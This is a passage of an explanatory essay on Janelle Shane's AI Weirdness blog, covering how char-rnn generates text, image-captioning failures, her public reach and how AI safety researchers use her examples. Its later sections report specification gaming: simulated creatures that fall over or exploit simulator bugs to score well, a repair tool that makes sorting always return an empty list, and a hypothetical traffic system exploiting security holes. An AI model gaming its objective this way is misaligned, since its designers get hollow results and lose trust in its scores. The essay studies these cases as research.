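# AI Weirdness and public understanding of AI failures and safety

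## What is AI Weirdness and how does it explain AI failures?

AI Weirdness is a humour blog about the mistakes of machine learning programs. Janelle Shane, an optics researcher based in Colorado, has written it since 2016. She gives a program a task slightly outside its intended use, such as naming guinea pigs or describing a photograph of an orange sheep, then posts the funniest results and explains what produced them. Most of the programs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers to fit a collection of examples (the training data), so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. The blog led to a book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019), whose title is a pickup line that a neural network generated, and to a widely watched TED talk.

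### From a lecture to chopped water

Shane traces her interest to 2002, when she was about to start at Michigan State University and heard Professor Eric Goodman lecture on the strange solutions that machine learning finds. She recalled two of his examples in *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, an interview with the magazine Penumbric. In the first, engineers used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to shape a car bumper that would crumple well. It produced an organic-looking structure that worked, though they were not sure how. In the second, chemists used an algorithm to look for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. They forgot to forbid putting every atom at the same point, so the algorithm did that. The atoms story resembles a typical AI Weirdness post because the program met the request as written, but people had left something important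 out of the request.

Shane went into lasers, and UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017), a profile from the university where she earned her doctorate in electrical engineering, describes neural networks as her hobby. The oldest posts in the AI Weirdness archive, from 2015, are about microscopic lasers and balls of tin under an electron microscope. Then she came across a list of recipes that Tom Brewe had generated with a neural network. The ingredients included shredded bourbon and chopped water, according to *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Scientific American's interview with Shane.

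She posted her own first attempt, *The Silicon Gourmet*, on 29 February 2016. She had used a 2010 MacBook Pro to train a network on downloaded recipes, and one of the results included an instruction to discard a head and turn it "into a nonstick spice". She told Recursor.TV, in *Janelle Shane and the Art of Neural Network Science*, that her experiments are closer to art and literature than to science, because she does not run them systematically and is looking for interesting mistakes. A post can therefore prove that a mistake happens, and often suggest why, but it can't show how common the mistake is.

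### How char-rnn writes a name

She generated her recipes with char-rnn, a program she still uses and one small enough to explain in full. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy released the code in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). He explained that, given a large chunk of text, it learns to generate similar text one character at a time. The "rnn" stands for recurrent neural network, a network that carries a running summary of the preceding text, stored as a list of numbers, from each character to the next.

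Suppose the text is a list of racehorse names, one to a line. Training starts with the network's adjustable numbers set at random. The network processes a stretch of the list character by character, and at each position it outputs a probability for every character that could come next, including spaces, apostrophes and the line break that ends a name. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the character that comes next. A probability of 0.5 for that character gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The procedure shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats these steps on many more stretches of text. It never uses the meanings of words, so the network can pick up information about horses and races only from the order of the characters.

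Shane's first post shows recipes generated at several stages of training. After a few tens of rounds, the output was jumbled letters, though mostly in lower case and with plenty of line breaks. A later version produced pages of ingredients. The next wrote a whole recipe, but the directions began with baking and had the source credit in the middle. The version with the longest training browned the meat at the start and served the dish at the end, but it could take only 65 characters into account at a time, so it could no longer use the title when it wrote the directions.

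After training, char-rnn generates text one character at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next character, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks a line break. One name that Shane's network produced in 2026 was "Thunder Swan". The table uses made-up probabilities to show how the network could complete that name after writing "Thunder S".

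| Text so far | Made-up odds for the next character | Drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder S | t 0.50, k 0.15, w 0.10, all others 0.25 | w |
| Thunder Sw | i 0.45, e 0.25, a 0.15, all others 0.15 | a |
| Thunder Swa | n 0.60, y 0.15, all others 0.25 | n |
| Thunder Swan | end of name 0.80, all others 0.20 | end of name |

Multiplying the four draws gives 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.0072, or about once in 140 tries. Equally invented odds for "Thunder Storm" (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.144) make the obvious name twenty times as likely. But Shane picks out the names she likes, and nobody would bother to post "Thunder Storm". "Swan" is funny because a reader who reaches the S expects a word about weather. Each letter of "Swan" is plausible given the letters before it, and the result has the right rhythm for a racehorse's name but the wrong noun.

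Misspellings build up in the same way. If each character has a 98 per cent chance of being acceptable, a twelve-character name comes out without errors 78 per cent of the time (0.98 to the twelfth power), and a 600-character recipe about five times in a million. The 98 per cent figure is also invented, and the calculation is simplified, since real errors are not independent of one another. So a tiny network can produce passable racehorse names but hopeless recipes. When Shane first tried the racehorse list, in *A neural net names racehorses* (2019), "Magic Creek" and "Desert Cat" could have passed for real entries, though "Culf Q's Wart" could not.

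"Chopped water" has the same cause. *The neural network doesn't understand ingredients*, another early post, lists "crushed water" and "grated fresh soy sauce" among the output. Shane's explanation is that the network learns only which kinds of words tend to follow which. In recipes, a word like "chopped" often comes before an ingredient, and water is an ingredient. A small network learns that pattern without also learning that "chopped" never comes before "water."

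### Sheep, a giraffe and a squirrel

Shane has also tested systems she did not train, where she has to infer the cause of a failure from the system's outputs. Her best-known case is the image-captioning service in Microsoft's Azure, which she described in an article that Nautilus reprinted as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). She submitted photographs of green, treeless hillsides without sheep, and the service reported sheep. She zoomed in on every speck to make sure it was wrong. People had labelled the training photographs by hand, and many of the photographs contained sheep. Shane inferred that the service had learned to associate the label "sheep" with the landscape.

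This result alone could have meant that the service was too ready to report sheep anywhere, so she also looked at how pictures of sheep in unusual places were labelled. Sheep indoors were labelled as cats, sheep on leads as dogs, and sheep painted orange as flowers. Goats in trees were labelled as birds, or possibly giraffes. Together, the two sets of results make a decent argument that the labels depended heavily on the background. However, she relies on selected examples and gives no error rate, and most of the examples in the accompanying Twitter thread came from a different program, NeuralTalk2.

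The giraffe post on AI Weirdness comes closer to a controlled test, because it used photographs of an animal unlikely to appear in any model's training data. A giraffe without spots was born at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on 31 July 2023, probably the first since one in Tokyo in 1972. In what she called an "entirely unscientific experiment", Shane showed pictures of it to two image models with public demonstrations, MMICL and InstructBLIP. MMICL repeatedly answered that a giraffe was standing next to a fence. InstructBLIP's description added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a small pink umbrella. When she asked InstructBLIP whether anything was unusual about the coat, one answer was that the giraffe appeared to be wearing a coat. Another was that the giraffe was brown, which was rare, and Shane briefly thought the model had identified the missing spots, but it never repeated that answer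 in further trials.

Shane then asked whether the animal was striped, spotted or plain, and the answer was "striped". When she listed "spotted" first, the answer was "spotted". A picture of an ordinary baby giraffe got the same range of answers, which suggests that the one near-correct reply was luck. Shane offers three reasons for the failure. Models do best on images like those in their training data, training favours the most likely answer over the correct one, and developers show their best results while she looks for the worst. Because she looks for failures, her examples may not be representative either. The findings cover only two models from August 2023.

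In *Interview with a squirrel*, Shane challenged an argument that a chatbot was sentient. In June 2022 the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, thought the company's chatbot generator LaMDA had come to life, a story that the linguistics blog Language Log discussed in *Sentient AI*. LaMDA was a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Part of the case for its sentience was an interview in which it described being conscious. Shane gave GPT-3, a comparable model from OpenAI, an opening line that introduced it as an advanced AI "who is secretly a squirrel". She wrote the reporter's questions and left the answers unedited. GPT-3 produced text about running, jumping and eating a lot of food. Given other opening lines, it answered as a tyrannosaur, a former vacuum-cleaner pilot, a Magic 8 Ball and the Chicago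 River.

Shane's squirrel interview tests the inference from "it says it is sentient" to "it is sentient". If a model will generate a fluent first-person account of being whatever the prompt describes, true or false, then such an account is very weak evidence that what it describes is true. One objection is that Shane's questions were leading. She agrees, but replies that the interviews about consciousness were leading too, and that online text is full of examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk. The demonstration shows that a transcript is not proof of sentience. It does not establish that LaMDA, which she did not test, lacked experience, and it does not undermine a belief in machine sentience held on other grounds, such as a theory of how consciousness arises in a brain.

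### The five principles

Shane condensed her lessons into five "Principles of AI Weirdness" in the introduction to her book, an extract of which Outlook Business published as *The weird world of AI*. In close paraphrase they are:

1. The danger of AI is that it is not smart enough, rather than that it is too smart.
2. AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm.
3. AI does not really understand the problem that people want it to solve.
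4. AI will nevertheless do exactly what people tell it to, or at least try its best.
5. AI will take the path of least resistance.

The last three principles describe a pattern that AI safety researchers call specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. The atoms piled on a single point illustrate all three. The hillside sheep fit the fifth principle, since grass was an easier cue than an animal. The first two principles are judgements about how capable AI is and where its danger lies, and they could go out of date while the other three stayed true.

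In the same introduction, she explains why she thinks pranks can teach something serious. The inner workings of these programs are often so tangled that their output is one of the few things an outsider can examine. She holds that an AI makes the same sort of mistakes when drawing a cat as when processing fingerprints or sorting medical images, but that the mistakes in the drawing are easier to spot because anyone can see that a cat has six legs. This is plausible for errors with a shared cause, such as a misleading pattern in the training data, but it is still an assumption. A comic example also cannot show how often a medical system goes wrong.

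### Motives, objectives and a worm

Much of Shane's teaching aims to stop people from anthropomorphising AI, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to it that it may not have. In her TED talk, she shows ice cream flavours generated by a neural network, including "Peanut Butter Slime", and asks whether the AI is trying to kill us or trying to do what we asked. She says that machines in films stop wanting to obey, but that today's AI is nowhere near smart enough for that.

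The change of vocabulary has practical consequences. Shane told Penumbric about a text generator that, when asked how many eyes a horse has, answered "four", two on the outside and two on the inside. Someone who thinks of this as lying will wonder what the program is hiding. Shane explains that the program was trained to predict the next characters in a sentence and so was "rewarded for sounding right", which means the sensible response is to check its facts. She explains bias the same way. A hiring program that learns to imitate past human decisions will imitate the prejudice in them, even if no one tells it an applicant's sex, because other details in a résumé indicate it. The remedies are therefore to test the program with applications from different groups and, where possible, to correct the training data.

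She sometimes describes AI in human terms herself. In 2016 she wrote that the recipe network "knows" to begin by browning meat and has "figured out" that lower-case letters predominate. Posts from 2017 on AI Weirdness credit neural networks with "talents" and an ability to "intuit their own rules". Most of these verbs are harmless shorthand. "It knows to brown the meat" means exactly that the network assigns a high probability to those words near the start of the directions. In the Penumbric interview, she uses "sneaky" for programs that pick up on hidden correlations. That word is harder to excuse because it implies that the program is concealing something, when it has only picked up on a correlation, such as one between postcode and race. Even the question in the TED talk still attributes a motive to AI, because it replaces rebellion with "trying to do what we asked".

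The pictures also make it easy for readers to attribute intentions to AI. The neural network appears in the blog and the book as a small box-shaped character, which is easier to like and remember than a table of probabilities. The book's official page advertises cartoons that help to explain "how AI understands our world", although one of the five principles is that AI does not really understand.

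In the talk, Shane puts AI's computing power at about that of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee. The comparison works as a joke to deflate hype, but it is a poor measurement because it puts animals and machines on one scale of brainpower. Char-rnn can write a racehorse name, which no worm can do, but it cannot find its way through soil. Shane raised much of this objection herself when she complained to Penumbric about people comparing the number of biological neurons with the number of artificial ones, since each biological neuron is far more complicated.

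### Back to the laptop

As text generators have improved, their output has become less funny. Shane has published drawing prompts every October since 2019, usually made with recent text generators. In *Botober 2023*, she complained that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their rivals had all been tweaked to produce generic, predictable text. She got her best results by asking GPT-4 to list her own earlier prompts, which it failed to do, while raising its "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its likeliest continuation. The output was dull and repetitive at low temperatures, garbage at high ones, and best at 1.2. Shane also worried about coherent output because people trust fluent text, she told Scientific American, pointing to AI-generated mushroom-hunting books that contain dangerous advice.

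In 2025 Shane went back to char-rnn and about 800 vintage jello recipes. *Botober 2025* included a "One Banana Salad" with no bananas in it and chopped water, which had also appeared nine years earlier. For 2026 she first tried Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, but gave up when it produced "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list. She then returned to char-rnn on her laptop and to the Jockey Club's list of 42,000 registered racehorse names (Shane, 2026, *Giddy up, it's Botober 2026*). The 31 prompts include "Lady Attackpot", "Speed Puddin" and "Excessive Wet".

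Char-rnn's one real advantage for teaching is that it learns only from the list Shane supplies, so a reader can trace an odd name back to its source. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial model. But horse names from a 2015 program are no evidence of how the systems people were using in 2026 fail.

Lately the blog has gone weeks at a time without covering AI. Several posts in September 2026 were about lasers in films and cartoons, and *Laser Light Cannon*, of 6 November, reviews a weapon from the animated series *Steven Universe*. Shane objects that it is stored without a lens cap and that the heroes drag it along the road behind a van. When one of them gets it to fire by thumping it and pleading, Shane explains that some real lasers need a jolt to start producing short pulses, and that laser scientists get superstitious about who delivers it.

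## Whom has it reached, and is there evidence that they learned from it?

Shane's TED talk has more than two million views on YouTube, magazines and public radio have interviewed her, and a university course used her book as its main textbook. Reviewers and teachers have also praised and recommended her work. But the evidence that people understood AI better afterwards is a handful of individual accounts. None of the reviewers, teachers and organisers discussed here reported testing what her audience learned.

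### Paint colours in the press

Shane first received wide coverage in May 2017, after she trained a network on paint colour names and it invented "Turdly" and "Rose Hork". *Best of the Bots* (2017), a post on an American Mathematical Society blog, noted mentions in Ars Technica, The AV Club and The Atlantic. New York magazine wrote about her on 30 May. By September, UC San Diego described an "onslaught of media coverage" in a press release about an animal shelter that had asked her to name its guinea pigs.

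How much of the explanation survived depended on who was writing. Language Log's *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* (2017) sent readers to Karpathy's technical essay first and to the paint colours second. The AMS blogger enjoyed the viral list but got more out of Shane's follow-up, which described how she had adjusted the algorithm to get better results. (The blogger thought "copper panty" only a marginal improvement.)

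Piepenbring (2017) joked in the Paris Review column *The Robots Are Color-Blind, and Other News* that robots can't stand colour and hold humans in contempt for finding beauty in it, offering Shane's network as proof. Probably nobody took this literally, but the joke depends on the idea that machines have motives, an idea Shane tries to talk people out of. Someone who read only that column would count towards her audience without having seen any of her explanations.

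Axios' *Odd, funny and scary words by a machine* (2018) was more careful. It covered a network that Shane had trained on material from MIT theses, and noted that the word "control" and the phrase "of a medical device" kept turning up, along with "tokamak", a type of experimental fusion device that MIT used to run. A network trained on one engineering school's theses would be a poor guide to theses in general. Axios also warned that Shane is trying to be funny, so her sense of humour affects the results, which is true of nearly everything on the blog.

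### Conference halls and TED

Shane also spoke to people who build such systems. On the morning of 8 March 2018, she had ten minutes at Strata, a data conference in San Jose, to show how algorithms fail, using silly datasets. Her talk, *Sprouted clams and stanky bean*, has an average rating of 4.89, apparently out of five, from nine people. They clearly liked it, but that is a small sample, and a star rating doesn't measure what anyone remembered.

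Shane also spoke in 2018 at Strange Loop, a programming conference in St. Louis. Her talk, *Machine learning failures*, began with problems the audience would have known from work: overfitting (when a program memorises its examples and misses the general pattern), noisy data and tasks that are too broad. She then promised to show how to use such mistakes deliberately to make art. In 2020 she gave an invited talk, *Farewell to Fart*, at a workshop on creativity and design at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. These invitations show that specialists found her worth hearing, but they provide little evidence about the general public, since most people in those rooms could already have explained what a neural network is.

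The TED talk reached far more people. Shane gave it in Vancouver on 18 April 2019, in a session on technology, according to TED's notes on the session, *Play* (2019). She began with ice cream, then discussed simulated robots that fall over instead of walking, and an image recogniser that was supposed to identify a fish called a tench but had learned to rely on other parts of the photographs. She finished with cases that had consequences, including a résumé sorter that discriminated against women and a fatal crash involving Tesla's autopilot.

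TED put the video on YouTube on 13 November 2019. Glasp's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* (2019), a page on a site that summarises videos, gives 2.8 million views. Net Literacy's *Best of TedX*, an entry in a list of AI resources, gives more than 1.3 million. Neither count is dated, so they may differ only because one is older, and they can't show how fast the audience grew. TED also hosts the talk on its own site. The number of views can also differ from the number of people who watched, because one enthusiast can watch several times and a teacher who shows the video to thirty students may add only one view.

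There is even less evidence about the book. *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* came out in November 2019, from a Little, Brown imprint in the United States and from Headline in Britain and Australia. Shane's page for the book lists its selection by a book club and its inclusion in two previews of the season's new books, but no sales figures.

The available figures for the blog count its posts, not its readers. One saved copy of the AI Weirdness author page shows 846 posts and another shows 850. The *AI Weirdness* entry in ooh.directory, a catalogue of blogs, lists 23 posts for 2022, 44 for 2023 and 16 for 2024, with a warning that its feed may have gaps.

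### Twenty minutes on the radio

Most coverage doesn't show how the audience responded, but a phone-in shows a little. Shane spent almost 21 minutes on the American radio programme Science Friday on 8 November 2019, and the transcript of that segment, *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), includes contributions from two audience members.

Tom, calling from Milwaukee, said that Shane's account of programs trying things out sounded like biological evolution, and asked whether the comparison held. Shane told him he was absolutely right. Some AI systems copy evolution directly, she said, and she described simulated organisms that learned to harvest energy from the simulation's arithmetic errors. Her account had led Tom to a real branch of the field that she had not yet mentioned, though he may already have known about it. The other listener to contribute, Matthew, tweeted to ask how machine learning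 differed from "true AI", since the conversation had mostly been about machine learning. Shane replied that people use "AI" for many different things, and that in her book she had chosen to use it to mean machine learning. Matthew had noticed a real ambiguity, and Shane gave her definition only after he asked.

She also demonstrated the method on the programme. The producers sent her a couple of hundred past topics, each a few words long, and asked for new ones. She explained that a network trained from scratch on so short a list would learn little English and would mostly copy the topics back. So she gave the list to a large network that OpenAI had already trained on internet text, and had it continue the list. The results included "pigeon foes", "horse cobra" and "muscles in the earth". Listeners heard why she had chosen that program as well as the funny results, whereas people who retold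 her paint colours usually left out the explanation.

The host, Ira Flatow, ended on a cheerful note. He took heart, he said, in knowing that AI couldn't do laundry yet.

### What reviewers took from the book

A reviewer in Physics World (2020) recommended the book to physicists as a "deft, informative and often screamingly funny primer", and showed what it had taught them by explaining its jokes. An ice cream flavour called "Necrostar with Chocolate Person" came from a network that had been trained on the names of heavy-metal bands before it was trained on ice cream flavours. This is transfer learning, in which a developer saves computing time by starting from a network trained on something else. A recipe for clam frosting resulted partly from the program's short memory. The reviewer then connected a robot that gets from A to B by growing tall and falling over with a hiring program that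 rejects CVs mentioning women's colleges, since both take a shortcut to a high score.

This is a good summary, and it links the comic case to the serious one as Shane intends. It shows that a science journalist who read the book closely could explain its ideas accurately afterwards, but such a reader may have known much of it beforehand. The review also has no real reservations and was written for people used to technical subjects. The reviewer said that programs could summarise a sports match but not review a book, "at least for now", because AI has a short memory. Large language models have since removed that limit.

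The Christian Science Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence still has a long way to go*, from April 2020, was just as warm but noted that the book concentrates on the lighter side of its subject. The reviewer gave two of the five principles and illustrated them with an algorithm that was meant to write programs that used as little power as possible, and wrote programs that were permanently asleep. The review also conveyed the darker material by describing a parole algorithm that was much less likely to recommend African-American prisoners for early release, because it had learned from the records of a justice system that had sentenced them more harshly.

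The Monitor's reviewer still came away comforted and persuaded that AI wouldn't be taking people's jobs in the near future. That forecast could turn out wrong even if everything the book explains about shortcuts and biased data is right. In an endorsement on Shane's page, the linguist Gretchen McCulloch warned worried readers that the book "may not exactly reassure you" but said it would leave them with a better understanding. Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are weak evidence of quality. But the contrast with the Monitor's review suggests that readers can agree on what the book explains and disagree about how worried to be.

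CT Lin, a physician who retired in 2026 after a career in medical informatics at a Colorado health system, shared a 2022 AI Weirdness post of drawing prompts and called it perhaps his favourite AI blog post of all time. "I have no words," he wrote in *AI Weirdness, #BOTober, classic from 2022* (Lin, 2026). He urged people to subscribe but did not say whether the post had taught him anything.

### In the classroom

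For her TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, Shane worked with a group of coders from Kealing Middle School. She says that they collected more than 1,600 existing ice cream flavours and that together they fed the list to an algorithm. The students therefore assembled the training examples, a part of machine learning that films leave out. This left them well placed to see that the network had only those examples to go on when it proposed "Strawberry Cream Disease". Shane doesn't say whether they did see this, as she moves straight from the list to the results.

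The most substantial use of Shane's book was at Wellesley College, where Carolyn Anderson made it the main textbook for *CS 232*, an undergraduate AI course, in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Anderson opened the syllabus by asking what AI is and whether humans should fear it. Students read the book alongside technical chapters from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. They answered short questions about each week's reading and came to class ready to discuss it. They lost marks for not taking part, but not for wrong answers. In autumn 2023, Anderson also gave quizzes in class and did not mark those for correctness either.

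Little of the course grade could have measured what students learned from Shane's book. Homework made up 70 per cent of the grade, and about three quarters of each assignment was Python programming. The rest of the homework, worth roughly 17 per cent of the grade (0.70 × 0.25), included mathematics and the evaluation of models as well as reflection on the readings. Students could do very well without learning much from the book, and what they did learn from it might not have affected their marks. The students had also taken computer science before, so they were not the beginners Shane wrote for.

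Shane's book was on Wellesley's spring 2024 reading list, *Resources*. By autumn 2026 it was no longer there, and Verity Harding's *AI Needs You* had joined the main readings. The list includes no explanation for the change. Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* stayed on the list although it is also from 2019, so the age of Shane's book, which came out three years before ChatGPT, may not explain its removal.

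Elsewhere, educators have mostly shared her work. The Inclusive Design Research Centre includes the TED talk in its collection of resources on AI and inclusion, where We Count's *The Danger of AI Is Weirder Than You Think* rates it "Beginner" and tags it as an introduction to AI design and machine learning, but sets no exercise. A teacher who watched the talk in 2025 resolved, in a blog post titled *The danger of AI is weirder than you think by Janelle Shane*, to show students how to test AI output, compare sources and recognise errors. The post doesn't report how any such lessons went.

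The education scholar Punya Mishra came across Shane's site while writing about generative AI and copied her method. In *AI is WEIRD*, Mishra (2023) asked the image generator DALL-E for educational illustrations and posted each prompt with its results. He added no commentary because he thought the images needed none, but he concluded that professional illustrators were not going out of business soon. He reran the experiment in March 2025 with a newer OpenAI model and found the results better.

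Without the commentary, a post of a bad diagram shows only that a model failed on one day. Shane usually also offers a possible reason for the failure, which is the part readers could apply to later models, as Mishra's own update suggests.

### A reader who used the idea

*I'm a Spotless Giraffe* is the best single piece of evidence that a reader learned from AI Weirdness. Ben Myers, a disabled blogger, wrote it after reading Shane's post about the giraffe without spots. He repeated her three reasons for the image models' failure and applied the second, that AI tends to "sand away the unusual", to himself. His arms are shorter than most, his hands bend inwards at the wrists and he has no thumbs. When he described his arms and hands to DALL-E and Midjourney, both produced standard ones, and he couldn't get rid of the thumbs by rewording the prompt.

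Shane's post was about programs that describe pictures, and Myers applied its reasoning to programs that make them. He also added a cause she had not discussed, arguing that the filters companies used to stop their generators producing mangled bodies also made it harder to depict a body like his. Midjourney's guidelines counted deformed bodies as a form of gore. More varied training data would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

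Myers took much more from Shane's post than the memory of a funny giraffe. However, he had run his experiments before he read it, so Shane gave him an explanation for something he had already seen. He was also someone who tests image generators and writes about them. Readers who laughed at the post and forgot it didn't write essays, so there is no way to tell how many of them there were.

### What a test would look like

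Shane told Scientific American that looking at glitches is "a fun way to get some intuition to take with you". Her example was someone who wonders whether AI could write the image descriptions for a presentation, remembers the glitches, and so knows to check the descriptions before using them.

Researchers could test this fairly directly by recruiting people who have never read the blog and randomly assigning them to read either the giraffe post or an article of the same length on something else. A week later, everyone would see the same set of AI-written image descriptions, some right and some wrong, and say which they would use. The set needs correct descriptions because a reader who has merely concluded that AI is stupid would reject everything, and would get full marks on a test made up only of errors.

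A test of learning also needs enough people. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). Each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Detecting a modest effect of 0.3 therefore takes roughly 180 people in each group. A class of 30, split in half, could reliably detect only an effect of about one full standard deviation, which would be very large for a single blog post. Even a teacher who did test a class on Shane's material probably couldn't tell a modest benefit from chance.

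Comparing the giraffe post with an unrelated article would not show whether the jokes helped, since a dull explanation of the same failure might work equally well. Testing that would require another group to read the post without the jokes. A further version could keep the jokes but change the verbs, so that a program "tries" and "knows" in one text and "assigns a high probability" in the other. Readers would then say how far they thought the program had intentions.

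## How have AI safety and AI ethics writers used it?

AI safety researchers have used Shane's work mainly as a source of examples. A popular list of AI systems that exploited loopholes in their instructions credits her jointly on four of its 62 entries, and two researchers who classify AI failures cite three of her posts. Her example of imaginary sheep also appears in a paper on why image recognition goes wrong. There is less evidence of AI ethics writers using her work.

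### The creatures that fell over

The clearest case of specification gaming that Shane has helped to spread involves simulated creatures that were meant to learn to walk. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, made creatures out of connected blocks, with a simple neural network to drive the joints. He let the bodies and networks evolve together, with the highest-scoring creatures in each generation leaving altered copies of themselves in the next. A creature's score was its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over.

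Some invented numbers show why falling pays. Take a creature's position to be its centre of mass, the balance point of its body. A short walker that manages 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in ten seconds. A uniform tower 10 metres tall has its centre of mass 5 metres up, and if it topples without its foot slipping, that point swings through a quarter circle and ends up 5 metres to one side. The tower's average speed is therefore 0.5 metres per second, two and a half times the walker's, although it spends over half the trial lying on the ground. (Tipped one degree from vertical in Earth's gravity, it would land after a little more than four seconds.)

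| Invented creature | Distance its centre of mass moves | Average speed over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Low block that twitches | 0.1 m | 0.01 m/s |
| Tower, 1 m tall | 0.5 m | 0.05 m/s |
| Short walker | 2 m | 0.20 m/s |
| Tower, 10 m tall | 5 m | 0.50 m/s |

A tower of height *h* moves its centre of mass by *h*/2, and a walker with speed *v* covers *vt* in *t* seconds, so the tower moves farther whenever *h* is greater than 2*vt*, which here means any tower over 4 metres.

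The table also suggests how evolution arrives at tall creatures that fall over. To walk, a creature has to move several joints in the right order, and one that manages only half of this usually goes nowhere. Falling takes no coordination, and every extra metre of height adds half a metre to the distance. In an early population where nearly all creatures only twitch, even a short tower that topples gets the best score, and its taller descendants score higher.

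Sims had to change the trial so that creatures used up the energy of their starting position before scoring began. A tower would have fallen by then and would score nothing, while the walker would still get its 2 metres.

The evolutionary program worked correctly, producing the average speed Sims had asked for. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame such behaviour on a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

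Correcting a scoring rule once isn't always enough. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into static towers, which scored well without moving. He then scored them on the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced creatures that scored nearly ten times better but still couldn't jump. They had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air and somersaulted as they fell.

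### From a laboratory joke to a spreadsheet

Researchers had been telling each other stories like these for years, often as comic relief in talks. Lehman and colleagues asked for them on mailing lists because they wanted to show biologists and others how inventive evolution can be inside a computer. They received 90 stories and published 32, with the researchers who had witnessed the events as co-authors.

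One of the stories came from William Punch of Michigan State University, whose algorithm had put every carbon atom at the same point. It is almost certainly the story that Shane heard in a lecture there in 2002, so she knew at least one of these anecdotes long before anyone collected them. In Punch's version, the physicists he was working with then corrected their model, but the algorithm's next results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

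On 13 April 2018, a few weeks after the paper appeared, Shane posted her own selection, *when algorithms surprise us*. She recommended the paper and retold her favourites, including the falling towers ("Why walk when you can flop?"). Her versions are broadly right but change some details. She wrote that the first jumping score was the height of the tallest block, but it was the height of the centre of gravity. She also described a sorting algorithm that "learned to delete the list". In the paper, a program-repair tool changed a faulty sorting program so that it always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list has nothing out of order.

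These changes don't affect the lesson. But Lehman and colleagues wrote the stories down partly because word of mouth is prone to error, and popular retellings can introduce new errors.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had started a list of her own by then. She posted *Specification gaming examples in AI* on 2 April 2018, combining several existing lists, and invited readers to send in more. A later stored copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. Exactly four of them give the credit as "Lehman et al, 2018 / Janelle Shane":

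- creatures that gained energy by clapping parts of their bodies together
- creatures that grew tall and fell over
- creatures that sank into the floor, so that the simulator pushed them out again
- creatures that flipped over on a pole when they should have jumped

Shane is credited for passing the examples on. A separate column lists the people who ran the experiments: Sims for the clapping and the falling, Nick Cheney and colleagues for the floor, and Krcah for the pole. The link beside Shane's name goes to the paper by Lehman and colleagues.

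Shane probably contributed little to the list. Krakovna first posted it eleven days before Shane's retelling, so Shane's name must have been added later, unless it refers to something she had shared elsewhere. Eight other entries credit Lehman and colleagues without mentioning Shane, so the compilers were evidently using the paper itself and would probably have found the falling creatures without her.

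### One example or sixty

Krakovna meant her list to be a resource for AI safety research and discussion. When LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the subject, reviewed its posts from 2018, one reviewer called concrete examples "a valuable shortcut when explaining safety problems". Another valued the list as a record. A third person had previously had to make up examples on the spot and liked being able to mention real ones in conversation.

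Krakovna's own argument depends on having many cases. She found that people who hear about a single case tend to reply that the designer should just close the loophole, and that this reply is much less convincing after 50 cases. She also thought the list had caught on partly because it was fun, and concluded that outreach works better when people enjoy it.

Krakovna has also treated the examples as evidence. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she called the evidence for specification gaming strong, citing more than 70 cases and similar behaviour in human systems. That is a fair conclusion about whether it happens and how many forms it takes. The list can't show how often it happens, because people don't submit cases where the system did what was intended, such as a robot that learned to walk. Shane's posts have the same limitation.

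Most of the cases come from games and simulations, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that they are relevant outside the laboratory because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designer, and designers make those everywhere. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assumed that the road network's software had no bugs or security holes. A capable enough system might find one and use it.

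Shane uses the same cases to explain how machine learning differs from ordinary programming, and a single example, such as the falling tower, is enough to make that point. She also advises the person setting the problem to be "very very careful" that the algorithm is solving the right one.

Her post ends with a joke that killing all humans is really hard, so if baking a delicious cake also solves the problem, machine learning will do that instead. Krakovna and colleagues are more worried about this preference for easy solutions. A weak algorithm may miss a loophole and end up doing roughly what its designer wanted, while a stronger one finds the loophole, so a small mistake in the specification matters more as algorithms improve.

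### The sheep in the research literature

The sheep that Microsoft's captioning service reported on empty hillsides had a more prominent role in machine learning research, although they are not on Krakovna's list. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks share a cause, which is that the network learns what they call a shortcut, a rule that scores well on the usual tests but breaks down when conditions change.

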